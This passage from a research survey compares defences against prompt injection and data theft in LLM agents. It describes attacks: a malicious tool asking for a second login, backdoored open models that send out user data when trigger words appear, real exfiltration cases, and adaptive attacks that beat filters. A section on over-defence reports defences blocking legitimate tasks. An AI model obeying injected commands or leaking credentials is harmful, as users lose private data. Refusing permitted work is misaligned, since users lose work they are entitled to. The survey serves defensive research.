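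1. The model asks the password manager for the logins. The gateway stores them and returns two IDs, HOTEL_REF and FLIGHT_REF. Only Book_Hotel may receive the value behind the first, and only Book_Flight the value behind the second.
2. The model proposes a call to Book_Flight with the date and FLIGHT_REF. The gateway adds the user's identity and the session, and writes out the complete request in a fixed format.
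3. The policy engine approves that exact request.
4. The executor checks that the request hasn't changed, that the approval is recent and that nobody has used it before. It then replaces FLIGHT_REF with the real login and makes the call.
5. Book_Flight's reply tells the model to call again with the hotel login. The model has only HOTEL_REF, and the executor won't replace it with the login, because Book_Flight isn't a permitted destination.

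At most, the attacker receives the ID itself, which is useless outside the system.

To tie an approval to one request, the gateway calculates

h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))

where ρ is the request, Canon writes it in the fixed format, and HMAC is a standard function that turns text and a secret key k into a short code. The policy engine's approval covers only h. The executor recalculates h from the request it receives, so if the model changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses.

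Ma and Schmid tested whether the system needs both the IDs and the executor's check. In 24 attacked scenarios from AgentLeak, no private data leaked through messages between agents when the IDs were on, even with the executor's check off. With the check on and the IDs off, data leaked in five. In a separate payment test, the executor blocked all four fraudulent requests, and all four went through without it. The samples are tiny, but the design gives good reason to expect this pattern, because refusing a payment can't undo an earlier leak between agents, and a model can still pay the wrong person when passwords are hidden from it.

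### What the model still learns

A model that received only IDs couldn't plan much, so the gateway adds a short summary of the hidden data, produced by fixed rules. The gateway keeps up to eight items from each list and the first 512 characters of each text field, and replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens. A diagnosis in the opening lines of a doctor's letter would therefore reach the model.

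Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one private detail. The summaries of the two inputs differed in 35 pairs, including every pair where the detail was within the first 512 characters of a message's text. Injected commands can also get through in those first 512 characters, although the gateway strips some suspicious markers.

The IDs also protect only the fields that the gateway recognises as private. When the researchers made it miss about 1% of those fields at random, protected data leaked in 3.6% of attacked scenarios. When it missed 20%, data leaked in 17.1%. Hiding up to 20% of the harmless fields by mistake caused no leaks and barely affected the agent's work, so a developer should hide a field when in doubt. One automatic detector found 99.2% of the private fields, but it found all of them in only 88% of tasks.

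This protection causes some tasks to fail. When not under attack, SecureClaw's agent completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks, about 9 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. If a user wants advice on a clause deep in a long private contract, the model may never receive that clause. Blocked calls disrupt tasks less, because the executor suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft. In a test of 50 attacked tasks, these suggestions raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%.

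Anthropic already protects GitHub credentials in a similar way. Its *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web keeps a user's credentials outside the environment where the agent works. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, a program that passes on network requests. The proxy checks, for example, that the changes are going to the permitted branch of the project, then attaches the real credential. An injected command can't steal the credential, but it may still be able to misuse it in ways the proxy allows.

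### A separate compartment for each app

Phones keep apps apart so that one can't read another's data. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. Each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. Spokes can't contact one another directly. A trusted program called the hub chooses the apps for each request, keeps the shared memory, and passes messages between spokes in fixed formats. It asks the user's permission before giving a spoke stored data or passing on a message, though users can make some permissions permanent.

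If the hub has both logins in its memory, it can give Book_Flight's spoke only the flight login. The injected command then reaches a model that has never had the hotel login. That model can request that login from the hub, but the hub compares the request with its plan for the task and warns the user if the request is unexpected.

The protection is weaker if the user types both logins into the request. The hub sends the user's query to the app that leads the task, so if Book_Flight led it, its spoke could receive both logins at the start.

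Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on systems using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, which always carried a warning, and these could succeed only if the user agreed. Among attacks that tried to steal one app's data through another, about 34% succeeded without isolation, and about 15% led to a permission request with it. The benefit depends partly on users reading the warnings, which is doubtful because of approval fatigue.

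Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of queries, and the agent's answers were as good as without it. Users, however, have to put in more effort. In one trial, a user gave a medical app their name, email address and details of heart surgery, then asked a flight app for a ticket. The system without isolation passed all of this to the flight app. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission first, and after refusing, the user had to give the flight app their name and email address again.

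Wu and colleagues don't try to stop attacks within a single app. A hostile email could still take over the email app, which has access to all the other emails. IsolateGPT also relies on the apps' descriptions being honest. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed that a malicious description could manipulate the hub's plan, and that malicious replies could disrupt or take over a task.

ACE avoids the first problem by planning before it reads any app descriptions. A model turns the request into general steps, such as "book a flight with this date and this login". ACE then matches each step to an installed app, checks where data would flow, and runs each app in isolation. Book_Flight's description can affect whether ACE chooses it, but can't add the hotel login to the step. ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent. Like CaMeL, it needs someone to write the data-flow rules, and it doesn't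 suit tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

### Limits on outgoing requests

A developer can't withhold data that the model needs to read, such as a private letter it has to summarise, but can limit what leaves the system. Zhang and Pei recommended several such limits in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), after demonstrating an attack called Back-Reveal.

Back-Reveal assumes that the model is compromised. An attacker publishes a modified open model that behaves normally until a user's question contains certain ordinary words, such as the names of streaming programs. The model then looks up the user's stored details and sends them out disguised as a routine search. Training and warnings cannot make such a model safe, so any protection has to come from outside it, such as limits on what the agent can send. Those limits should also help against injected commands,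 because they apply regardless of why the agent sends the data.

Zhang and Pei tested two filters that inspect the text a search returns, but they did not test their own recommendations. The filters let through about 99% of the attacker's replies when those replies contained only relevant information. The stolen data was in the outgoing request, which the filters didn't examine.

Their first recommendation is an allow-list of the only addresses that web tools may contact. The user can then no longer ask the agent to look something up on a site that isn't on the list.

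They also recommend limiting how much each tool sends and how random its web addresses look. Encoded data tends to look random, which a program can measure as entropy. If character i makes up a share pᵢ of a text, the entropy per character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a long text uses each of 64 characters equally often, its entropy is 6 bits per character, while ordinary English has about 4. An entropy limit could therefore detect a long encoded conversation. But a password made of eight different characters would pass, because its entropy is only 3 bits per character. Legitimate web addresses can also contain long random strings, such as sign-in codes, which would cause false alarms.

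A limit on the volume of data sent works regardless of how the data looks. Ten requests of 100 characters each, with 64 possible characters, can carry at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. That limit would prevent the theft of a whole mailbox, but dozens of passwords would still fit within it. It would also stop a user from sending a scanned passport to an airline. Zhang and Pei's proposed check for values that came from stored memory is better suited to short secrets, if the software can recognise them.

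Under their remaining limit, an agent that has read private memory couldn't send an arbitrary outside request in the same run without explicit permission. For example, a user would have to approve a search for restaurants near the hotel named in a private email. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the Tokyo booking, which has to send a private login. SecureClaw's reference IDs could avoid this problem, because the model can arrange the booking without reading the login.

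### When the permitted destination is the thief

An allow-list controls where a request goes, not what it contains. If the attacker runs Book_Flight's server, any list that permits the booking also lets the attacker receive private data placed in the booking request.

A list is more useful if Book_Flight is a program on the user's computer that makes bookings with a real airline. The user could run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that lets it contact only the airline. Its hidden code could still collect the hotel login, but couldn't send it to the attacker's server.

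An attacker may also find a way to receive data at a permitted address. Willison describes how, in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor made Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because the allow-list included Anthropic's domain. In a 2025 case, Salesforce's allow-list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads. Regular reviews of the list would have caught the expired domain, but stopping the Cowork upload would have required checking whose account was receiving the files.

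### What deployed products restrict

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against relying on a list of trusted sites, because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact web address. An agent may open it automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it in public. An address with the hotel password added to the end would be new to the crawler, so the agent would have to try another site or the user would have to approve the link. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the user may also see the information that would be sent.

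This makes personal links, such as a private booking page, less convenient to use, because a public crawler shouldn't have found them. It also doesn't prevent every leak, because an attacker can publish several pages and learn something from which one the agent opens. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests keeping copies of pages and blocking repeat visits, but says some leakage would probably remain.

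Anthropic had to close a gap of this kind in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following such links, so Claude can no longer use it to explore a site one link at a time.

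Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets the commands it runs change files only in the project folder and contact only approved domains. By default the commands can still read most of the disk, so the network limit is the main protection against private files being sent out. Anthropic warns that the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and that data can be stolen through a broad approved domain such as github.com. Some development tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's other tools. To confine a local Book_Flight tool, a user has to run it separately in the sandbox software, which Anthropic has released for this kind of use.

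Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts may reduce approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many thefts the sandbox prevents. OpenAI also gives no theft rates in its descriptions of its link check and Lockdown Mode, its strictest setting.

Lockdown Mode reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed it as a way to cut off the last stage of a theft. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to saved copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It turns off deep research and agent mode, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and may stop it from displaying images. Injected commands can still arrive in a saved page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI doesn't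 guarantee that it prevents every theft.

On a personal account, Lockdown Mode also blocks apps from using live outside services or making changes when doing so would conflict with its protections, so the user probably couldn't book the Tokyo trip. In an employer-managed workspace, administrators decide which apps stay on. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust and to avoid actions whose effects an attacker might observe. An administrator who mistakenly trusted Book_Flight and enabled it would leave the route to the attacker open.

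## How do the defences compare when tested side by side?

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, but it completed only about 30% when Ma and Schmid ran it on the same benchmark. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave it more open-ended tasks, and it completed none. CaMeL's design was the same in all three tests, but the models and tasks differed. The developers used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while Ma and Schmid used the much weaker GPT-4o mini. AgentDyn sets tasks that no model can fully plan in advance. Differences between defences' scores from separate papers may therefore partly reflect the models and tasks used.

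### What a fair comparison keeps the same

The definition of a successful attack can matter as much as the model. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when the scoring also checked the arguments passed to it. The rates differed because the user's own task often needed the same tool. In the Tokyo example, the first method would count every flight booking as a theft, since the user and the attacker both want the agent to call Book_Flight.

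The test software that Shaw audited also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks to the agent, but counted all of them as attempts. One open model had an attack success rate of 62.8% under the old software and 0% under the corrected version.

Costs are even harder to compare. When Narisetty and colleagues tabulated the costs reported in the papers on seven defences, they found figures for only two, CaMeL and RTBAS, and those came from different models.

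*ToolFence* (2026) gives a useful list of what to hold fixed when comparing defences: the model version, the attacks, the limit on tool calls, the length of replies and the rules for retrying after an error. It counts a crash as a failed task but not as a successful attack, so a defence that keeps crashing the agent gets a lower utility score.

### One model, seven set-ups

Ma and Schmid held most of these conditions fixed, but they were comparing their own system, SecureClaw, with its rivals. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, with the same tasks and scoring. Three of the rivals are new to this report. IPIGuard plans the tool calls in advance as a graph of their dependencies, then follows it. DRIFT also starts with a plan, which limits the calls and their arguments, but a language model can approve departures from it. Faramesh is a server outside the agent that checks each proposed action against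 a policy.

On AgentDojo, Ma and Schmid also ran Progent, which applies rules to each tool call, and CaMeL, which fixes the program of calls in advance. The table adds AgentDyn results for the same model. All values are percentages, and a dash means these studies didn't run the test.

| Defence (GPT-4o mini) | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentLeak: leaks in tool arguments | AgentLeak: leaks in answers, messages or memory | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack |
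|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 70.1 | 100 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| IPIGuard | 15.3 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 78.6 | – | – |
| DRIFT | 2.4 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 72.2 | 3.4 | 18.3 |
| Faramesh | 22.9 | 60.8 | 100 | 94.0 | – | – |
| Progent | 3.8 | 60.8 | – | – | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| SecureClaw | 0.6 | 60.8 | 0 | 3.2 | – | – |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw let through 4, DRIFT 15 and Progent 24. With no attack running, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The other defences completed between 58 and 63 of the 97 tasks, which is too close to rank them on utility, since SecureClaw completed 59 in one run and 55 in a repeat. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 56.6% for SecureClaw, 53.6% for Progent, 52.8% for DRIFT, 52.0% for IPIGuard, 47.7% for Faramesh and 31.0%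 for CaMeL, so most of the defences helped the user finish the task during an attack.

SecureClaw's measured utility depends partly on trusted code that turned its reference IDs back into real values before the benchmark scored the results. When Ma and Schmid switched this translation off, the agent completed 45 of the 97 tasks, compared with 55 in the matching run with it on. Translating the IDs before scoring is reasonable, since they stand for the right values, but the published figure applies in practice only if the translation works wherever a user would need it.

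### Where the data leaked

AgentLeak's column for tool arguments is the most relevant to a malicious tool like Book_Flight. Without a defence, the leak rate was exactly 100%, which suggests that every scenario contained an attempted leak by design. If so, the column measures how many attempts each defence stopped, but not how often an agent would make one. DRIFT stopped 93% of the leaks and IPIGuard 76%, so both look much more useful against a malicious tool than the next column suggests.

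In the 496 attacked scenarios behind that column, leaks through messages between agents fell from 92.7% of runs to 50.0% with IPIGuard and 48.0% with DRIFT. But leaks through final answers rose from 33.5% to 56.3% with IPIGuard and 51.2% with DRIFT, and leaks through memory also rose slightly. Ma and Schmid don't explain the increases. With SecureClaw, 15 runs leaked through the final answer, one through a message and none through memory.

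AgentLeak's broad definition of a leak favours SecureClaw. SecureClaw completed 77.0% of the tasks without an attack and 74.6% with one. There are no matching figures for the other defences, so the benchmark doesn't show how much their protection reduced task completion.

The results on Agent Security Bench are weaker evidence about malicious tools, because Ma and Schmid used only attacks placed in the user's own request. Of 2,000 such attacks, 91.7% succeeded with no defence, 99.6% with IPIGuard and 87.8% with DRIFT. Both defences plan from the request, so their failure is unsurprising when the attacker has written part of it. Faramesh and SecureClaw stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 3.7% of tasks with Faramesh, compared with 88.9% with SecureClaw, which offers the agent a safe alternative after blocking a call. Ma and Schmid supplied Faramesh's policies themselves, and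 a team that knew Faramesh better might have written more effective policies for the other two benchmarks.

Overhead was measured only for SecureClaw. A policy check took about 15 milliseconds, or 149 when two separate services shared the work. A call to a language model takes roughly 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. The measurement leaves out network delays between servers and most of the work of carrying out an approved action.

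*AutoDojo*, by a second research group (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial check on these results. It tested ten defences on five models, including one of the group's own, and its fixed attack was the one Ma and Schmid used on AgentDojo. CaMeL again reduced task completion the most, on four of the five models, while Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. With GPT-4o mini, DRIFT reduced it by 18 points, compared with 10 in the SecureClaw study. *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which may explain the difference.

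### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo favours defences that fix a plan at the start. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such a change, and paired them with attacks to make 560 test cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20.

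Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. Suppose a benign Book_Flight tool replies that the airline has emailed a code to confirm the booking. The agent has to open the mailbox, find the code and enter it, though the user mentioned none of this. CaMeL wrote its program before the reply arrived, so the program has no step for the code. Progent may not have given the agent access to the mailbox. It can update its policy, but Li, Wen and colleagues found that it assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and that the errors built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

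With GPT-4o mini, the undefended agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks, the agent defended by DRIFT completed 11, and the agent defended by Progent completed 4. The researchers had told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Some of the failed tasks might have succeeded if a real user could have approved access to the mailbox.

DRIFT did better than Progent on AgentDyn, and three of the six researchers who created AgentDyn had also developed DRIFT. But DRIFT's lead depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, the agent completed 1 task under DRIFT and 9 under Progent, while with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it completed 17 under DRIFT and 10 under Progent. Under CaMeL, it completed no tasks with any of the models.

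### Over-defence

A defence can score well on security by refusing legitimate work or making it fail, which researchers call over-defence. CaMeL's result on AgentDyn is the extreme case, because it let through no attacks but completed no tasks, just as a switched-off agent would have.

Filters can also stop the agent from completing its tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that look for injected commands in tool outputs. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% and ProtectAI cut it to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI. The classifiers couldn't distinguish an attacker's instruction from a request to enter a confirmation code.

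Some over-defence appears only during an attack. With the newer version of Meta's PromptGuard, the same agent completed 60% of tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack, because the filter discards the whole tool output when it detects a command. If it detected an attacker's comment on the page about Tokyo, the user would lose the rest of the page too. This would protect the hotel login, but PromptGuard still let 27.2% of attacks through.

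Over-defence is hardest to justify when the model already resists the attack. Without a defence, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, and 5 of the 560 attacks succeeded. With Progent, one attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 tasks. In the tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so nearly any defence would have appeared to work well. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Haiku completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

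A model can also look secure because it is too incapable to carry out an attacker's instructions. Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B completed 10% of AgentDyn tasks, while Meta-SecAlign, the version trained to resist injected commands, completed 55%. Attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against Llama and 9.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The training may have improved security by more than this 2.9-point difference, because the trained model was also far better at carrying out instructions of any kind. Li, Wen and colleagues consider Meta-SecAlign the most practical of the defences they tested, though attacks on it succeeded more often on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, where about one in fifty did.

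### Deciding on the basis of what the agent reads

In their survey, Wang and colleagues test eight defences on GPT-4o mini, using tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. Their benchmark, AgentPI, distinguishes five kinds of attack. In four, the attacker tries to make the agent call the wrong tool, fill in a false value, take the wrong branch of an "if" instruction or get a calculation wrong. In the fifth, the user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions, and the attacker adds an instruction to the document.

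Progent and Melon (which tests whether outside text is driving the agent's choice of action) stopped nearly all attempts to switch tools or exploit a document's authority. They did little against attacks that inserted false values, such as an attacker's address in a message the user did ask for, led the agent down the wrong branch of a task, or corrupted its calculations. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when nobody was attacking. Simple changes to the prompt, such as marking outside text or repeating the user's request, left the agent able to do its tasks but added almost no security.

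This study also has the best comparison of running costs, because it measured every defence on the same tasks. The table gives each defence's running cost as a multiple of the undefended agent's.

| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Melon | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Tool Filter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Progent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Before a task starts, Tool Filter removes tools that seem irrelevant. Tool Filter and Progent look faster than using no defence because they end some tasks early. Time per completed task would be a fairer measure, and Progent would look much slower by it.

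### Putting a price on a leak

Which defence is best depends on how bad a leak is compared with a failed task. Let u be the share of tasks completed without an attack, a the attack success rate, q the share of tasks in which someone attacks, F the cost of a failed task and L the cost of a leak. If attacks are rare, then approximately

expected cost per task = (1 − u) × F + q × a × L

Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and that each failed task costs the user $1 of time. With the AgentDojo results in the first table, the expected costs for 1,000 tasks are:

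- **If a leak costs $100:** $330 with no defence, $392 with SecureClaw and $701 with CaMeL.
- **If a leak costs $10,000:** $3,447 with no defence, $455 with SecureClaw and $701 with CaMeL.
- **If a leak costs $100,000:** $31,778 with no defence, $1,028 with SecureClaw and $701 with CaMeL.

Using no defence is therefore cheapest when a leak costs little, as with a password the user can quickly change. SecureClaw is cheapest for costlier leaks, and CaMeL for the costliest. For a reader who doubts SecureClaw's results because its developers produced them, DRIFT is the cheapest choice in the middle range, at about $640 when a leak costs $10,000.

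Two options cost the same when

L / F = (u₁ − u₂) / [q × (a₁ − a₂)]

SecureClaw becomes a better choice than no defence when a leak is about 300 times as bad as a failed task, and CaMeL becomes a better choice than SecureClaw at about 48,600 times. If attacks were ten times as common, both thresholds would be a tenth as high. The second threshold is very uncertain because it depends on SecureClaw's four failures. CaMeL had no failures in 629 attacks, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, in which case CaMeL might be no safer than SecureClaw.

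The calculation treats every successful attack as a leak, although some AgentDojo attacks have other goals, such as an unauthorised payment. The result also depends on the model. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, Progent is worth using if a leak is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a failed task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resists most of the attacks without a defence, the threshold is about 81,000 times. Li, Wen and colleagues used an old attack template that newer models have probably been trained on, so a better attack would lower that threshold.

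## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static tests, in which researchers choose the attacks without regard to the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, is a fixed template that the software fills in with each goal. The resulting rate measures how well a defence resists that template. A real attacker can write a different attack if the template fails, and can study the defence first if its developers have published it. An attack is adaptive if its author designs or adjusts it to beat a particular defence.

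Static tests also get easier over time, because developers can train models and filters on published attacks. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated methods to search for effective attacks, while researchers still tested defences mainly on handwritten attacks.

Years earlier, many defences for image-recognition systems resisted fixed attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them, as Ma and colleagues recount in *AutoDojo*. A later team broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, so a developer's own adaptive test may not be enough either.

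### Twelve defences under pressure

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers, and most of the others address injected commands. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

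The attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95% against spotlighting, which marks outside text, and from 2% to 96% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected commands. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but 71% of attacks still succeeded. Attacks on Melon succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

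Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates show that the defences can be beaten, but they don't measure how often real attackers would succeed. Some of the automated attacks had access to a filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. The researchers mostly used each defence's original test, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences, and some of the tests didn't involve theft. The study didn't test any monitor with fixed rules or any information-flow control, so it provides no evidence about Progent or CaMeL.

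*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests behind the good results of two trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign. The developers had mostly tested whether an attacker could make the model print one fixed phrase. Jia, Shao and colleagues tested many attacker goals and scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task. The table shows the results for an automated attack on Llama 3 8B, along with the model's score on ordinary tasks.

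| Version of Llama 3 8B | Existing attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The developers had reported 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign against this kind of attack, so much of the defences' apparent success came from the narrow choice of goal. They had also reported no loss of utility, but they had compared their models with a very different, older one. The attack needs access to the model's weights, so it works only on open models, and its scores come from only 50 cases.

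Adapting an attack doesn't always strengthen it. When Jia, Shao and colleagues adapted a simpler, handwritten attack to SecAlign, the attack's score fell from 0.06 to 0.04. A low success rate for an adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the adaptation was poor.

### The retest of Progent

Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model updates. Its developers aimed several adaptive attacks at that model and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules.

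They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites (banking, Slack and office work) with every attacker goal in the same suite. They left out the travel suite because the model got stuck in very long loops. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template meant to get the policy writer to authorise the malicious call. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

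| Measure | Suite | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| | Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| | Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack | Banking | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| | Slack | 47.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| | Office work | 56.3 | 28.5 | 27.1 |
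| | Mean | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. The defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and keep updating them. In the office tasks, the undefended agent followed none of the injected commands, so Progent had no successful attacks to prevent, yet the share of tasks completed fell by half.

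The 2.6% success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording aimed at the policy writer also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions, but they didn't check this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Progent cut the rate sharply, say from 50%, or whether the attack was too weak to test Progent and would have succeeded only about 3% of the time anyway.

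The weak model also limits the results. Even when asked directly, it could achieve only three of the six attacker goals in the office suite. A more capable agent could carry out more complicated thefts, and a more capable policy writer might be harder to mislead, or easier to mislead in other ways.

The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same tasks and attacks with the randomness in the model's replies set as low as possible. They show that the result is repeatable, not that another attack would fail. In banking, the percentages correspond to 4 successes in 216 attempts with the standard attack and 8 with the adaptive one, too few to tell whether adapting the attack helped. Narisetty and colleagues call their result preliminary. Their employer, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

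### Stronger attackers

AutoDojo is a larger adaptive test of a policy-based monitor than the Progent retest, which Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, describe as the only one published. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites the injected text over six rounds for each target and receives only the number of times each version succeeded. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, as percentages. DataFilter is a trained model that removes injected commands from tool outputs. ROPE, the group's own defence, blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted text.

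| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

Rewriting the attack text helped the attacker against all three filters and against DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgement. It didn't help against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. Some attack success rates fell because the attacker in the tests had to produce new text even when a known attack worked better. A real attacker could simply use the known attack.

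Progent did worse with some other models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. On requests that leave the choice of action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 5 out of 24. The sample is small, but these are the kind of requests for which a policy is hardest to write in advance.

The attacker in AutoDojo was also far from the strongest possible. It didn't know which defence it faced, and it practised against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a different helper model than the final test did. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates for those two defences as lower bounds.

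*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much stronger attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes while searching for a command that works. The targets included four versions of Gemini and several leading open models. More capable attackers succeeded more often against every target, including models previously considered robust. Fewer than 1% of attacks from a public contest between human testers still worked on recent Gemini models, so even human-written attacks go out of date once developers defend against them.

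Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so their results are strong evidence against relying on the model alone but don't show whether external monitors work. They also gave the attacker a harmless goal in each of the 100 scenarios, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. This was to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instruction separately from whether it recognises harm, so a model that fails the test might still refuse to send a password.

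Two tests from October 2026 support using external rules. *PACE*, by Li and colleagues, reports that a small adaptive search failed on all 30 targets that went beyond the user's request. *Only What You've Signed up For* describes CoDA, which restricts the actions a model can generate to those allowed by a policy fixed before the model reads any hostile text. An attacker who knew about the defence and could refine each attempt compromised the undefended agents but never succeeded against CoDA with ideal policies, which are hard to write in practice.

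### A harder target, or an untested one?

Some researchers think that fixed rules outside the model are fundamentally harder to defeat than filters and trained models, which react to wording that an attacker can keep changing. A rule that lets Book_Flight receive only the flight login works the same way however persuasive the injected command is. The attacker has to find a harmful call that the rules allow, or mislead a part of the system that is a language model. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, which they say developers stopped by fixing the structure of database queries after attempts to recognise hostile queries had failed.

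The opposing argument is that nobody has attacked these systems as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked filters and trained models. Narisetty and colleagues take this argument seriously too, since attacks on filters and trained models also had success rates near zero until Nasr and colleagues brought in hundreds of people and large amounts of computing power. The published attacks on Progent consist of a few handwritten designs and some brief automated searches.

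Those attacks also mostly tested fixed rules where they are strongest. AutoDojo and the Progent retest changed the wording of commands but kept AgentDojo's goals. An attacker who knew the rules would choose a goal the rules permit, such as getting the hotel password into an unrestricted free-text field. In both tests, the attacker also wrote only text that honest tools returned, so neither test covers a malicious description of Book_Flight. Narisetty and colleagues say that attacks that stay within an agent's permissions should be tested next.

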